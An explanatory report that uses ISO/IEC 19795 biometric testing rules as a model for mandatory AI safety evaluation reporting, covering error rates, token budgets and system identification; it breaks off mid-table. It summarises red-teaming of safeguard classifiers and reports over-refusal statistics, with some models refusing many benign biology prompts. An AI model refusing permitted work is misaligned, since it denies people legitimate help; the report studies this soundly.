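# Biometric performance testing standards as a model for mandatory reporting of AI safety evaluations

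## What biometric performance standards are and what AI evaluation reports are

Biometric performance standards are published rules for measuring and reporting how often a system that recognises people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice makes mistakes. The main ones belong to the ISO/IEC 19795 series. An AI safety evaluation tests an AI model's dangerous capabilities, its harmful behaviour, or the safeguards its developer has put around it. Developers describe these tests in model reports (also called system cards or model cards), which present a model and its evaluation results. If governments require developers to report AI safety results, can the rules that made biometric test results comparable make these results comparable too?

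A face matcher has one task, to determine whether two pictures show the same person, and in a well-run test the tester already knows the answer. Few AI safety tests are this simple. Only some of the biometric rules depend on this simplicity.

### How a biometric system reaches a decision

Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the framework document of the series, sets out the steps that nearly all biometric systems follow. At an airport gate that checks faces, for example, a camera first captures a sample, which is a photograph. Software locates the face, checks that the picture is good enough, and extracts features, which are measurements that repeat across pictures of the same person and differ between people. The system compares those features with a reference, which the traveller supplied earlier at a stage called enrolment,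 and produces a comparison score that is usually higher for a closer likeness. If the score exceeds the decision threshold, which the operator can set, the system declares a match. A decision policy then turns matches and non-matches into an outcome for the traveller, for instance by allowing three attempts before the gate stays shut.

Such a system can make two kinds of error. A comparison is mated if both samples come from one person and non-mated if they do not. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mated comparisons that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mated comparisons that it wrongly declares a non-match. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, gives the extreme case of a system that rejects everybody, which has an excellent FMR and an FNMR close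 to 100%. A buyer therefore learns very little from an accuracy claim that gives only one of the rates.

The airport gate performs verification. The traveller claims to be the person in the passport, and the system compares one sample with one reference. In identification, the system compares the sample with a whole database and returns a list of candidates, which may be empty. Phillips, Martin and colleagues give as examples police searching fingerprints and mug shots, and agencies checking whether one person has applied several times for welfare benefits. Error rates for one use do not apply directly to the other. Suppose a matcher wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of samples from different people. At the gate, an impostor who tries once has a one in 10,000 chance of getting through. If the police search a database of 10,000 other people's records with the same matcher and threshold,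 they should expect about one false match per search.

Results also depend on the kind of test. In a technology evaluation, the tester runs algorithms on a fixed collection of stored samples, so the result can be repeated. In a scenario evaluation, volunteers use a complete system, with its own sensor, in a simulated setting, so the result is repeatable only as far as the tester controls that setting. An operational evaluation measures a system in real use, where the tester may have no sure way of knowing who was in front of the camera.

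### Where ISO/IEC 19795 came from

In the 1990s people who tested biometric systems had no agreed method. In 1994 the leaders of the US Biometric Consortium asked the field about the repeatability and reproducibility of its measurements, meaning roughly whether a laboratory would get the same result twice and whether a different laboratory would get it too. In *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, Mansfield and Wayman (2002) found conflicting protocols in two decades of technical literature. Even single organisations had run several tests, each by a different method.

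The vocabulary was also inconsistent. Writers on large-scale identification called it a "false rejection" when a system wrongly matched a sample to somebody else's record, while writers on access control called the same error a "false acceptance". If two vendors each advertised a false rejection rate of 1%, one could have meant wrong matches and the other missed matches.

Mansfield, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and Wayman, of San José State University, issued the first version of their guide in February 2000. They wrote that no guidelines for designing a test protocol had existed before it. The British test programme then tested seven vendors' products, covering six biometric technologies. Mansfield and Wayman learned a good deal from these tests about the first version's shortcomings, and they revised it.

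The international standard came next. ISO and IEC, through which national standards organisations agree common documents, share a committee on information technology, JTC 1. Its biometrics subcommittee, SC 37, prepared Part 1 of the 19795 series, which appeared in 2006 and in a second edition in May 2021. The second edition brought the terms into line with a common biometric vocabulary and added detail on transaction times, computing workload and graphs. It repeats whole sentences of the 2002 guide almost unchanged. Both documents list kinds of testing that they don't cover, such as security and user acceptance. Mansfield and Wayman conceded in the guide that these were "possibly more important" than error rates. The 2021 edition has no such remark, and it adds safety to the list.

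Agreement on method did not settle what a test result means. In *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, a 2010 conference paper, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield wrote that the field had still not fully resolved the questions of 1994. They argued that a test measures everything present in it, including the sensor, the volunteers' attitudes and the noise in the room, and that the resulting figure is "usually only a proxy for what we want to measure". They concluded that testers must state how they expect others to use their results. That advice is hard to follow in any public reporting regime, because readers will use a published figure for purposes the tester never considered.

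The series has grown to include Part 10, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), which contains requirements for estimating and reporting how performance varies between demographic groups. ISO has marked both Part 1 and Part 10 for revision. A draft third edition of Part 1 went to a twelve-week ballot of ISO's national members in 2026. The German standards body DIN's listing of the draft, *Information technology* (2026), gave 15 September as the end of the public comment period. The second edition was still in force in mid-2026. The scope ISO/IEC published for the draft repeats the 2021 scope word for word, so the revision is unlikely to change what kind of document Part 1 is.

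### What Part 1 settles and what it leaves to others

The conformance clause in Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795 applies to the test, not the system being tested. A performance test conforms if the tester plans, runs and reports it according to the document's requirements. The phrase "tested to ISO/IEC 19795" is therefore not a mark of quality, though it is easily mistaken for one. A very bad face matcher can go through a fully conforming test, and the report will show its poor performance.

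Part 1 defines the metrics and the rules for running a test, and it lists what the report must contain. Ten items of test detail are mandatory:

- the system tested, including its algorithms and sensors
- the test organisation, with the place and date
- the type of evaluation
- its size
- the test subjects and how the tester recruited them
- the test environment
- the time between enrolment and recognition
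- the quality and decision thresholds
- the control of other factors that might affect performance
- the test procedures, including any abnormal cases left out of the analysis

Two more items are optional: the estimated uncertainty of the results and an explanation of any departure from the guidelines. Reports also include the relevant error rates.

Part 1 contains no pass mark. Its scope includes checking a system against "specified performance requirements", but somebody else has to specify them. The tester also has to collect or find a test set, because Part 1 does not supply one. ISO standards are voluntary, so Part 1 does not bind anybody by itself.

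The research literature shows how little a voluntary standard can achieve alone. Part 1 deprecates single-number summaries of accuracy, but Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, found that published studies still lead with them, and that speaker recognition papers tend to report a different summary from iris papers. Their survey of headline metrics includes two well-known face matchers, FaceNet and ArcFace. The FaceNet paper gave its result at an FMR of one in 1,000, and the ArcFace paper gave results at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Ahmed and Imtiaz had to run both matchers on the same pairs of images to rank them, because the published figures can't be compared.

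So the phrase "biometric standards" covers several arrangements that different bodies run, and it is worth keeping four layers apart.

The measurement standard fixes what the numbers mean and what must accompany them. ISO/IEC 19795 belongs here.

The performance threshold is the error rate a system must not exceed. It comes from whoever bears the risk, such as a buyer, a certification scheme or another standard. *Position* collects the maximum acceptable FMR and FNMR from several major standards, and these are the pass marks people sometimes look for in Part 1.

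In an independent test, someone other than the vendor measures performance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs the best-known example. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that NIST has run independent evaluations of face recognition since 1999 and has tested more than 400 algorithms submitted by developers. NIST long called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page, it has since split the programme into one part for verifying identity and one for other kinds of image analysis.

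Whether the public sees a result depends on the legal duty to publish. Some governments and certification schemes have added such duties to the voluntary standard.

A government can have any of these layers without the others. Without a measurement standard, a duty to publish would produce many reports that nobody can compare. Vendors that have a standard but no duty to publish can release only their flattering results. Much of the imprecise discussion of "standards for AI" comes from asking for one layer and expecting the benefits of another.

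### AI safety evaluations and model reports

AI safety evaluations fall into three broad groups. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, such as deceiving the person it works for. A safeguard test measures how well protective measures hold, typically by having people try to get harmful help from a model trained to refuse it.

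In an AI evaluation, the tester assembles a set of tasks or questions, then sets the model up with instructions, settings that govern how it generates text, and perhaps tools such as a web browser. A grader, which may be an answer key, a human expert or a second AI model, scores the model's responses. The tester combines the scores into a figure, and the developer decides what the figure means for the model's release.

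A change at any of these steps can alter the final number. Suppose two developers each publish that their model gave harmful help on 2% of requests. One sent 500 plainly worded requests to the model, once each, and had another AI model mark the answers. The other paid skilled people to attack the finished product, allowed them fifty tries at each request, and counted the request as a failure if any try produced harmful help. The second product is very probably much harder to misuse, but a reader who saw only the two percentages would think the products were equally safe.

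Biometric testers dealt with this kind of problem by listing what a report must contain, and some writers on AI have proposed the same solution. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, did so in *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), a comment on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. It objected that the request for a "methodological description" was too vague, because developers would interpret it differently and leave out details others need to reproduce the test. It wanted the guidance to name the required items: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the text-generation settings) and evaluator models (AI models that act as graders).

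McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, went further and drafted a reporting standard in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. They began with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard covers what an evaluation tests, how the tester conducts it and how the result informs decisions, and it comes with model examples and a three-page template. Outsiders can use the standard to judge whether a model report gives enough detail to assess the rigour of the tests. STREAM is a candidate for the reporting half of the measurement layer, but Part 1 also governs how the tester runs the test, including who may serve as a test subject.

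SC 37 excluded from Part 1 any measurement of people who deliberately try to subvert the system, for instance by holding up a mask or a printed photograph. The error rates in an ordinary biometric report therefore describe people who use the system as intended. A safeguard test on an AI model, by contrast, is meant to measure how well the safeguards withstand people trying to subvert them, and a capability test matters mainly because such people exist. Part 1 is therefore a stronger precedent for reporting measurements carefully than for measuring safety.

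### Face recognition testing as a precedent for AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) had already drawn on biometric testing to argue that governments should build their own capacity to measure AI systems. One of its main examples was NIST's 2019 audit of face recognition, which covered more than a hundred systems, found significant disparities between demographic groups, and came with some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. The paper proposed that governments continuously test commercially available systems against datasets prepared in advance, among other uses to check compliance with regulation. The plan did not require privileged access to companies' internal information, so governments would do the measuring and developers would not have to report anything.

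The AI company Anthropic came closer two years later, when it proposed that NIST build a testbed for large language models along the lines of the Face Recognition Vendor Test. *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), its memo to the congressional appropriations subcommittees that oversee NIST's funding, describes a testbed that NIST would run centrally. Developers would take part voluntarily and could use it to catch risks before release and compare their models with the best available. Anthropic estimated that a stronger NIST programme on AI, including the testbed, would need about 22 more staff and $15 million above the 2023 budget.

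Anthropic cited the face recognition programme as proof that a testbed can both improve safety and promote innovation, because developers compete on it. The record is consistent with that claim but does not establish it. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* recounts NIST's finding that face recognition software became 20 times better at searching databases between 2014 and 2018. Deep neural networks took over the field in the same years, and the software would have improved a great deal even without public rankings.

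Both proposals borrow the idea of independent testing. Anthropic's memo lists disclosure standards among the things a better-funded NIST could develop, but it does not mention ISO/IEC 19795 or a legal duty to report. A limited search found no proposal that starts from the biometric reporting rules and examines whether a law could impose similar ones on AI developers.

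## Error rates and the settings at which they must be reported

### From scores to a curve

A face matcher's false match rate depends on the threshold used. At a threshold T, the false match rate, FMR(T), is the share of non-mated comparisons that score at or above T, and the false non-match rate, FNMR(T), is the share of mated comparisons that score below T.

A toy test shows where the numbers come from. Suppose five mated comparisons score 91, 84, 77, 62 and 48, and ten non-mated comparisons score 66, 51, 40, 33, 27, 22, 18, 15, 9 and 4. Three possible thresholds give these results:

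| Threshold | Wrong matches | FMR | Wrong non-matches | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | none | 0% | 62, 48 | 40% |
| 60 | 66 | 10% | 48 | 20% |
| 45 | 66, 51 | 20% | none | 0% |

The tester runs the matcher once, stores the scores and counts the errors at each threshold afterwards. ISO/IEC prints code for this in an annex to Part 1 of the 19795 series. (The code counts a score exactly equal to the threshold as a non-match and the main text counts it as a match, which matters only if many comparisons share a score.)

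Each threshold gives one point on the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which plots FMR on the horizontal axis and FNMR on the vertical. Part 1 advises against linear axes when error rates span several orders of magnitude, because the good systems all crowd into one corner. Logarithmic axes separate them. Part 1 also warns that dropping awkward scores before drawing the curve "will lead to external criticism of the test results".

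Some products return only a match or a non-match at the current security setting. The tester must repeat the comparisons at several settings, which may be as crude as low, medium and high. Part 1 forbids the shortcut of letting a genuine user try again at ever more lenient settings until the system accepts. That would confuse the effect of extra attempts with the effect of a lower threshold.

### The people a DET curve can leave out

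FMR and FNMR cover only completed comparisons. Two other rates cover failures before that point. The failure-to-enrol rate is the share of enrolments in which the system cannot create and store a usable reference, for example because a person's fingerprints have worn smooth. The failure-to-acquire rate is the share of later attempts that produce nothing the system can compare, because the camera captured no image, the software found no face, or the quality check rejected the picture.

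A vendor can therefore improve its FNMR by tightening the quality check. The difficult pictures never reach the matcher, so the matcher can't get them wrong. To undo this, ISO/IEC defines a generalised false reject rate, which for a system that allows one attempt is:

GFRR = FTER + (1 − FTER) × FTAR + (1 − FTER) × (1 − FTAR) × FNMR

The generalised false reject rate counts people who could not enrol, people who enrolled but then gave no usable sample, and people whom the matcher wrongly rejected. It combines the failure-to-enrol rate (FTER), the failure-to-acquire rate (FTAR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose a vendor with a strict quality check has an FNMR of 1%, an FTER of 3% and an FTAR of 5%, which gives a generalised rate of 8.8%. A competitor with a laxer check has an FNMR of 2%, an FTER of 0.5% and an FTAR of 1%, which gives 3.5%. On FNMR alone the first vendor looks twice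 as good, but its product turns away two and a half times as many genuine users.

A conforming report must include the two failure rates, but the generalised rate is optional. If the tester doesn't know one of the failure rates, they must state in the report that it is unknown. This is one of the easiest rules in Part 1 to follow and one of the most useful, because a blank could otherwise mean that the rate was zero, that nobody measured it or that someone chose to withhold it.

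### Two systems with the same summary score

Part 1 requires the report to give FMR and the corresponding FNMR over the range of thresholds tested, and recommends a DET plot when there are several operating points. The single-number summaries it deprecates include the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where FMR and FNMR are equal.

Consider two hypothetical matchers, A and B, each with an EER of 1%. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, A's FNMR is 2% and B's is 15%. A border agency that operates at that FMR and handles 100,000 honest travellers a day would send 2,000 of them to a human officer if it used A, and 15,000 if it used B. The EER doesn't show this difference because it is measured at a setting where one impostor attempt in 100 succeeds, and few border agencies would run a gate at that setting.

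The gap comes from the spread of the scores. If scores follow bell curves, lowering the FMR from 1% to 0.01% means raising the threshold by about 1.4 standard deviations of the non-mated scores. B's mated scores vary about as much as its non-mated scores, so the higher threshold cuts deep into them. A's mated scores vary about five times as much as its non-mated scores. Measured against that wide spread, the same move is a small step, and it costs few genuine matches. Under the same assumption the ranking reverses at lenient settings:

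| FMR | FNMR of A | FNMR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 1% (the EER) | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 15% |

B may be the better choice for sorting holiday photographs. Because the two systems' curves cross, no single number can rank them correctly for every use.

ISO/IEC does allow an overall figure of merit, provided that the method reflects how people will use the system, including the consequences of each error and the level of security they want, and that the report explains the derivation. A border agency could meet the first condition by deciding how much weight to give each of its two errors, whereas the equal error rate (EER) has a built-in weighting that nobody chose.

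The main rule doesn't ensure that buyers can compare reports, however. A tester who tries only one threshold can satisfy it by reporting one pair of rates, and a rival can do the same at a different threshold. Part 1 makes each report interpretable, but to make the two comparable, a buyer, a certification scheme or a law has to require a common operating point, such as "FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000", or curves that cover the same range.

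### Safeguards have a threshold too

Many AI safeguards work much like a biometric matcher. A second, usually smaller model, called a classifier, scores each exchange for signs of harm, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. The system can let a harmful request through or refuse a benign one, and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

Biometric buyers usually fix the FMR, the security error, and accept the resulting inconvenience, while safeguard developers tend to fix the benign-refusal rate and then see how much harm gets through. Developers do this because they can measure benign refusals on ordinary traffic, whereas harmful requests come from people who change their methods once they learn what the safeguard catches.

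Suppose two classifiers, C and D, both refuse 0.1% of benign requests. At that setting, C misses 10% of harmful requests and D misses 40%. If each receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, both refuse about 1,000 benign requests, but C stops nine of the harmful ones and D stops six. The comparison is easy because both are tested at the same benign-refusal rate. If the reporting rules didn't fix that rate, D's developer could adjust the threshold for the test so that D refuses 1% of benign requests and misses only 5% of harmful ones, publish the 5%, and then run the product at the 0.1% setting, where it misses 40%.

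The share of blocked requests that are harmful also depends on how rare harmful requests are. In the example, C blocks about 1,009 requests, and fewer than 1% of them are harmful. On a test set that is half harmful and half benign, C would score 99.9% on this measure at the same threshold. In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, and the classifier catches a share d of those and wrongly refuses a share b of the rest, the harmful share of everything it blocks is pd / (pd + (1 − p)b). Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a safeguard that blocks nothing handles 99.999% of the requests in the example correctly.

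The two error rates don't have this problem, since each describes only one class of request. A developer can measure them on any mixture of harmful and benign requests, provided the requests in each class resemble real ones. A mandatory report should therefore give the two rates and state separately any estimate of how common harmful requests are. Because harmful requests are rare, an operating point is useful only if it refuses very few benign ones. At a benign-refusal rate of 1%, the operator would turn away 10,000 harmless users to catch at most ten harmful requests.

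### What safeguard developers and testers publish

The closest proposal to a common rule is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It makes seven recommendations. Developers would report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, together with false-positive rates on benign prompts. They would also report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once someone has. They would report separately for each major deployment configuration, because a developer may put different safeguards on the same model for different customers. The remaining recommendations cover tightening safeguards as models become more capable, reassessing them after new findings, and giving access to vetted researchers.

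This would disclose both error rates, which is the larger part of the ISO rule. But under the recommendation as GovAI summarises it, a developer could report the benign-refusal rate at any threshold it likes. With one pair of rates from each company, readers would face the same difficulty as the buyer with two conforming biometric reports. The report also sketches composite "safeguard levels" combining results from several kinds of safeguard. Part 1's condition for an overall figure would suit these levels well. Developers would publish how each level was derived and tie the derivation to the threat the safeguard has to meet.

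*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for 52 models. It gave each model 398 biology prompts that it should refuse to answer for general users and 144 that it should answer, and repeated each prompt ten times. Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest rate of the 52.

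The published figures are single points rather than curves because outsiders cannot change a developer's threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% of the dangerous prompts and answered 78.7% of the benign ones, making it slightly more permissive than Sonnet 4.6 on both. These figures are not enough to tell whether the two models have equally good safeguards at slightly different settings or one model's safeguards are better.

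Knowing both error rates also helps in interpreting changes to a model. Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in the first test and 73.5% in the second, while the share of benign prompts it answered barely changed. A stricter threshold alone would normally have made it refuse more benign prompts, so Google had probably improved the safeguard itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from refusing 67.2% of the dangerous prompts to 52.3%, also with little change on benign prompts. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-5.5 already answered nearly all the benign prompts, so even a looser threshold could barely have raised that share.

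Anthropic's papers come closest to biometric practice. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that detected the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives for three sets of benign requests. The safeguard could add at most 0.5% to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. False positives were limited to 5% on single-turn WildChat queries, and the increase on OR-Bench, a benchmark for wrongful refusals, was also limited to 5%. In a test on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's live service, the chosen setting caused an additional 0.38% to be refused, or about 19 conversations.

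A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems, including a rebuilt version of the old one. Paid testers searched for attacks, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt older system | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
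| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final production system | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The refusal column is nearly a benign-refusal rate, because harmful requests make up so little of live traffic. The last column measures how often skilled attackers found a serious vulnerability, rather than a miss rate, so it depends on who they were and how hard they tried. Its counts are also too small to separate the last three systems with any confidence. The same paper contains one proper pair of error rates. Cunningham and colleagues took a detector that reads the model's internal activity and set it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, about 1.4% of stored attacks succeeded, though they add that their scoring method may understate the success rate.

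The paper also shows how much the refusal rate depends on the choice of benign requests. The first two systems in the table had thresholds that gave a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but one refused 0.073% of live traffic and the other about half that. The internal detector flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of benign prompts in *BioTIER*, several hundred times the 0.05% in this table. The models differ, and *BioTIER* also counts refusals by the model itself, but most of the gap surely comes from the prompts, because Marshall and colleagues deliberately wrote many of theirs to be only just safe to answer. A standard that requires a benign-refusal rate would have to specify the set of requests on which developers measure it, because otherwise they could meet the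 same 0.1% with very different products.

Anyone can test an open classifier across its full range of thresholds. Shieldstral gives each query a violation score and leaves the cutoff to the user. The biotechnology software company LatchBio tested it on concealed biological threats and routine research tasks. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that no cutoff worked, because Shieldstral tended to score the routine tasks as more dangerous than the threats. A report at a single threshold might have left readers wondering whether the tester had picked a bad setting.

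### Capability tests have no threshold

A test of whether a model can break into a computer network produces a success rate, and it has no setting that trades one kind of error for another. The tester does control the resources available to the model, mainly the number of attempts at each task and the amount of computing per attempt. Testers usually measure the computing in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

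A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose a model solves 5% of tasks on one attempt, and a tester then allows fifty attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt at every task had an independent 5% chance of success, the new score would be 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. If the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, the score stays at 5%. Nobody can tell from the single-attempt score which case applies. Biometric testers have the same problem with gates that allow several tries, and ISO/IEC requires them to measure the error rates of multi-attempt transactions directly instead of calculating them from single comparisons. An AI reporting rule could adopt that requirement almost word for word.

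*CT0* (2026), which introduces a cybersecurity model, accepts best-of-several scores as upper limits for judging risk. It argues against plotting them on the same axis as scores from single attempts at a fixed budget, because much of the difference between the two comes from the extra computing.

AI evaluations also have a counterpart to the failure-to-acquire rate, because some models refuse test questions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that two models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of its biology test sets but did very well on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, its score is 30% when refusals count as wrong answers and 75% when they are left out. The lower figure understates what the model knows, and the higher one may also be inaccurate, because the refused questions are unlikely to be a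 random sample. Leaving out failures in a biometric test makes the product look better, while counting refusals as wrong answers in a dangerous-capability test makes the model look safer than it would be if someone got past its safeguards. The remedy in both cases is to publish the failure or refusal rate next to the score, or to state that it is unknown.

### How scores rise with the computing budget

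*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives some of the clearest measurements of how token budget affects performance. AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by a roughly similar amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau.

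*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial gains from larger token budgets in cybersecurity, mathematics, academic questions and computer-terminal tasks. It also concludes that a fixed budget increasingly understates the best models as models advance. The Decoder's article on AISI's work on the subject, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents …*, reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some needed 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens.

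A token cap causes more error on long tasks than on short ones. AISI explains that long tasks use more tokens, so a cap cuts them off first while short tasks still get a full attempt. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A report with a low cap can therefore be most misleading about long tasks, which are often the ones a regulator worries about.

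A larger computing budget doesn't always improve results, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a test in which gains slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens, and doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with BOTS v1, a defensive security benchmark. Success on Cybench rose with spending, but the size of the gains varied considerably. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models, and extra spending did not meaningfully improve results. A regulator therefore can't apply a standard correction to a score from a low-budget test, and someone has to run the larger test instead.

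### Could a budget serve as an operating point?

A required token budget would solve part of the problem. If every developer had to report single-attempt success at, say, 10 million tokens per task, readers could compare models and follow progress from year to year. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI already limits models to 2.5 million tokens in one series of cyber tests so that results stay comparable.

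The same series shows how quickly such a number becomes outdated. AISI found that two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks even under the cap. ITPro quotes AISI's explanation that without the cap the success rates would be too high to calculate the measure. The cap is now partly a way of keeping the test difficult. Capped results are fine for tracking a trend, but they give only a lower bound on what these models could do for a determined attacker.

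A more basic difference from a threshold is that the attacker, not the system's operator, chooses the budget in a misuse scenario. The operator runs the gate at one threshold, and a stricter one turns away more honest people. A larger attack budget doesn't produce a second kind of error. It only costs the attacker more money, and that amount falls as computing gets cheaper. A fixed budget is therefore better treated as a test condition, like the lighting in a face recognition trial, than as an operating point.

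Results are better reported as a curve over a range of budgets, and Part 1 contains a precedent for this. Biometric devices differ in how long they need to capture a good sample, and a tester can't always impose the same time limit on all of them, so ISO/IEC suggests measuring how long each transaction takes and plotting the error rate against the time allowed. McFadyen and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. They suggest reporting capability as a function of the amount of computing used, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide shared range.

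Producing such a curve need not take much more computation than testing at the highest limit alone. *Beyond Success Rate* uses completed runs to work out which would still have succeeded under a lower limit, just as a biometric tester calculates error rates at every threshold from one set of stored scores. But Part 1 notes that people present their faces or fingers more carefully when the threshold is strict, so stored samples are not fully independent of the threshold in use when they were collected. Similarly, a model that knows it has few tokens left may work differently from one whose completed run is cut off afterwards. A few real runs at the lower limits would show how large the difference is.

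A DET curve runs from the threshold that accepts everyone to the one that accepts no one, but a curve of score against budget ends wherever the tester's money ran out. A mandatory report would therefore need to give the largest budget tried and state whether the score was still rising at that point. It would also need to use a standard unit for the budget. Tokens are easy to count, but their price varies between models, and a token count leaves out spending on outside tools such as paid search, which *Beyond Success Rate* included in the costs of its defensive tests.

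AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the common positions of a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. They agree that reports should describe the elicitation in each evaluation, and that report templates help others repeat the work. They did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. For computing budgets, a workable division would be for the rule to fix the form of the curve and the unit, and for a technical body to revise the required range every few months.

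## Describing the exact system that was tested

An error rate, or a curve of success against the amount of computing used, describes one set-up. Unless the report identifies that set-up, nobody can repeat the test or check that the product on sale is the one tested.

### What a biometric report must identify

ISO/IEC lists the tested system first among its mandatory items, and asks for details of its algorithms, sensors, user interface and supporting hardware. All of these affect the error rates, though a vendor may think of only the algorithm as its product. A poor camera gives the algorithm poor pictures. A screen that shows people their own fingerprint helps them place the finger better next time. Even two sensors of the same model can perform slightly differently.

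The report must also give the quality and decision thresholds used in the test, and any different thresholds recommended for the target application. Readers can then see if a vendor had its gate tested at one threshold but advises airports to run it at another.

Before collecting data, the tester must find out whether the system needs modifications for the test and whether these would alter its performance. The tester must also find out whether the system updates a person's stored reference after each successful use, because such a system changes during the test. Afterwards, the tester must keep enough information to repeat the evaluation under conditions as close as possible to the original.

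### Four ways to treat an influencing factor

An annex to Part 1 lists dozens of things that can affect a biometric result, including beards, heel height, humidity and a subject's mood. No tester can control them all. ISO/IEC requires the tester to decide in advance how to treat each influencing factor, and allows four choices:

- vary it deliberately and report its effect
- hold it constant throughout the test
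- randomise it, so that it doesn't favour any system
- ignore it, on the judgement that its effect is negligible

The standard gives the example of comparing two systems when the test supervisor's skill or personality might affect the results. The tester could measure the difference between supervisors, use one supervisor throughout, or assign enrolment attempts to supervisors at random. The tester may ignore the supervisor's effect only if prior evidence shows that differences between supervisors are small compared with differences between the systems.

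Holding a factor constant makes a comparison cleaner, but the result may not apply where that factor differs. If one excellent supervisor helps every volunteer, the test compares the systems under excellent supervision, which an airport may not have.

The annex also suggests how to record these decisions. In one of its examples, a face system could hardly enrol anyone who wore glasses, so the tester asked people to take them off. This workaround was sensible but would have hidden a serious defect on its own, so the tester also recorded how many people wore glasses, which allowed the failure-to-enrol rate to include them.

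### How FIDO ties a result to a product

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, runs certification programmes for biometric components and for face matching in remote identity checks. It adds pass marks to ISO/IEC's reporting rules, so it must specify exactly which product has passed.

The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) calls the product under test the "target of evaluation". The target must include all the hardware and software used, from capturing the sample to making the decision. A vendor therefore can't submit only a matching algorithm and have the laboratory test it on high-quality photographs from another source.

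A company that makes fingerprint sensors may sell them to several phone manufacturers, each of which puts the sensor under different glass. The vendor therefore writes an Allowed Integration Document, which lists the changes a manufacturer may make. The laboratory and the vendor then agree on a range of configurations for the laboratory to test, such as different thicknesses of glass, and FIDO's secretariat must approve the range. The laboratory can assess some changes on paper, such as whether a protective cover would interfere with a camera, but it must run a test if the paper analysis is inconclusive.

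In the identity-check programme, FIDO announces results for a "uniquely identified product", and the vendor must supply a separate target for each permitted integration. If the product is only software, the vendor supplies it in a self-contained package that the laboratory alone controls during the test. An earlier version of the rules, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, also required the laboratory to include the product's configuration files and settings in its report.

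The certificate gives the product's name and version. The FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024) sets out what a vendor must do when a certified component changes. A "delta certification" is a shorter procedure that updates the existing certificate.

| Change to a certified component | What the vendor needs |
|---|---|
| A change already in the Allowed Integration Document | Nothing further |
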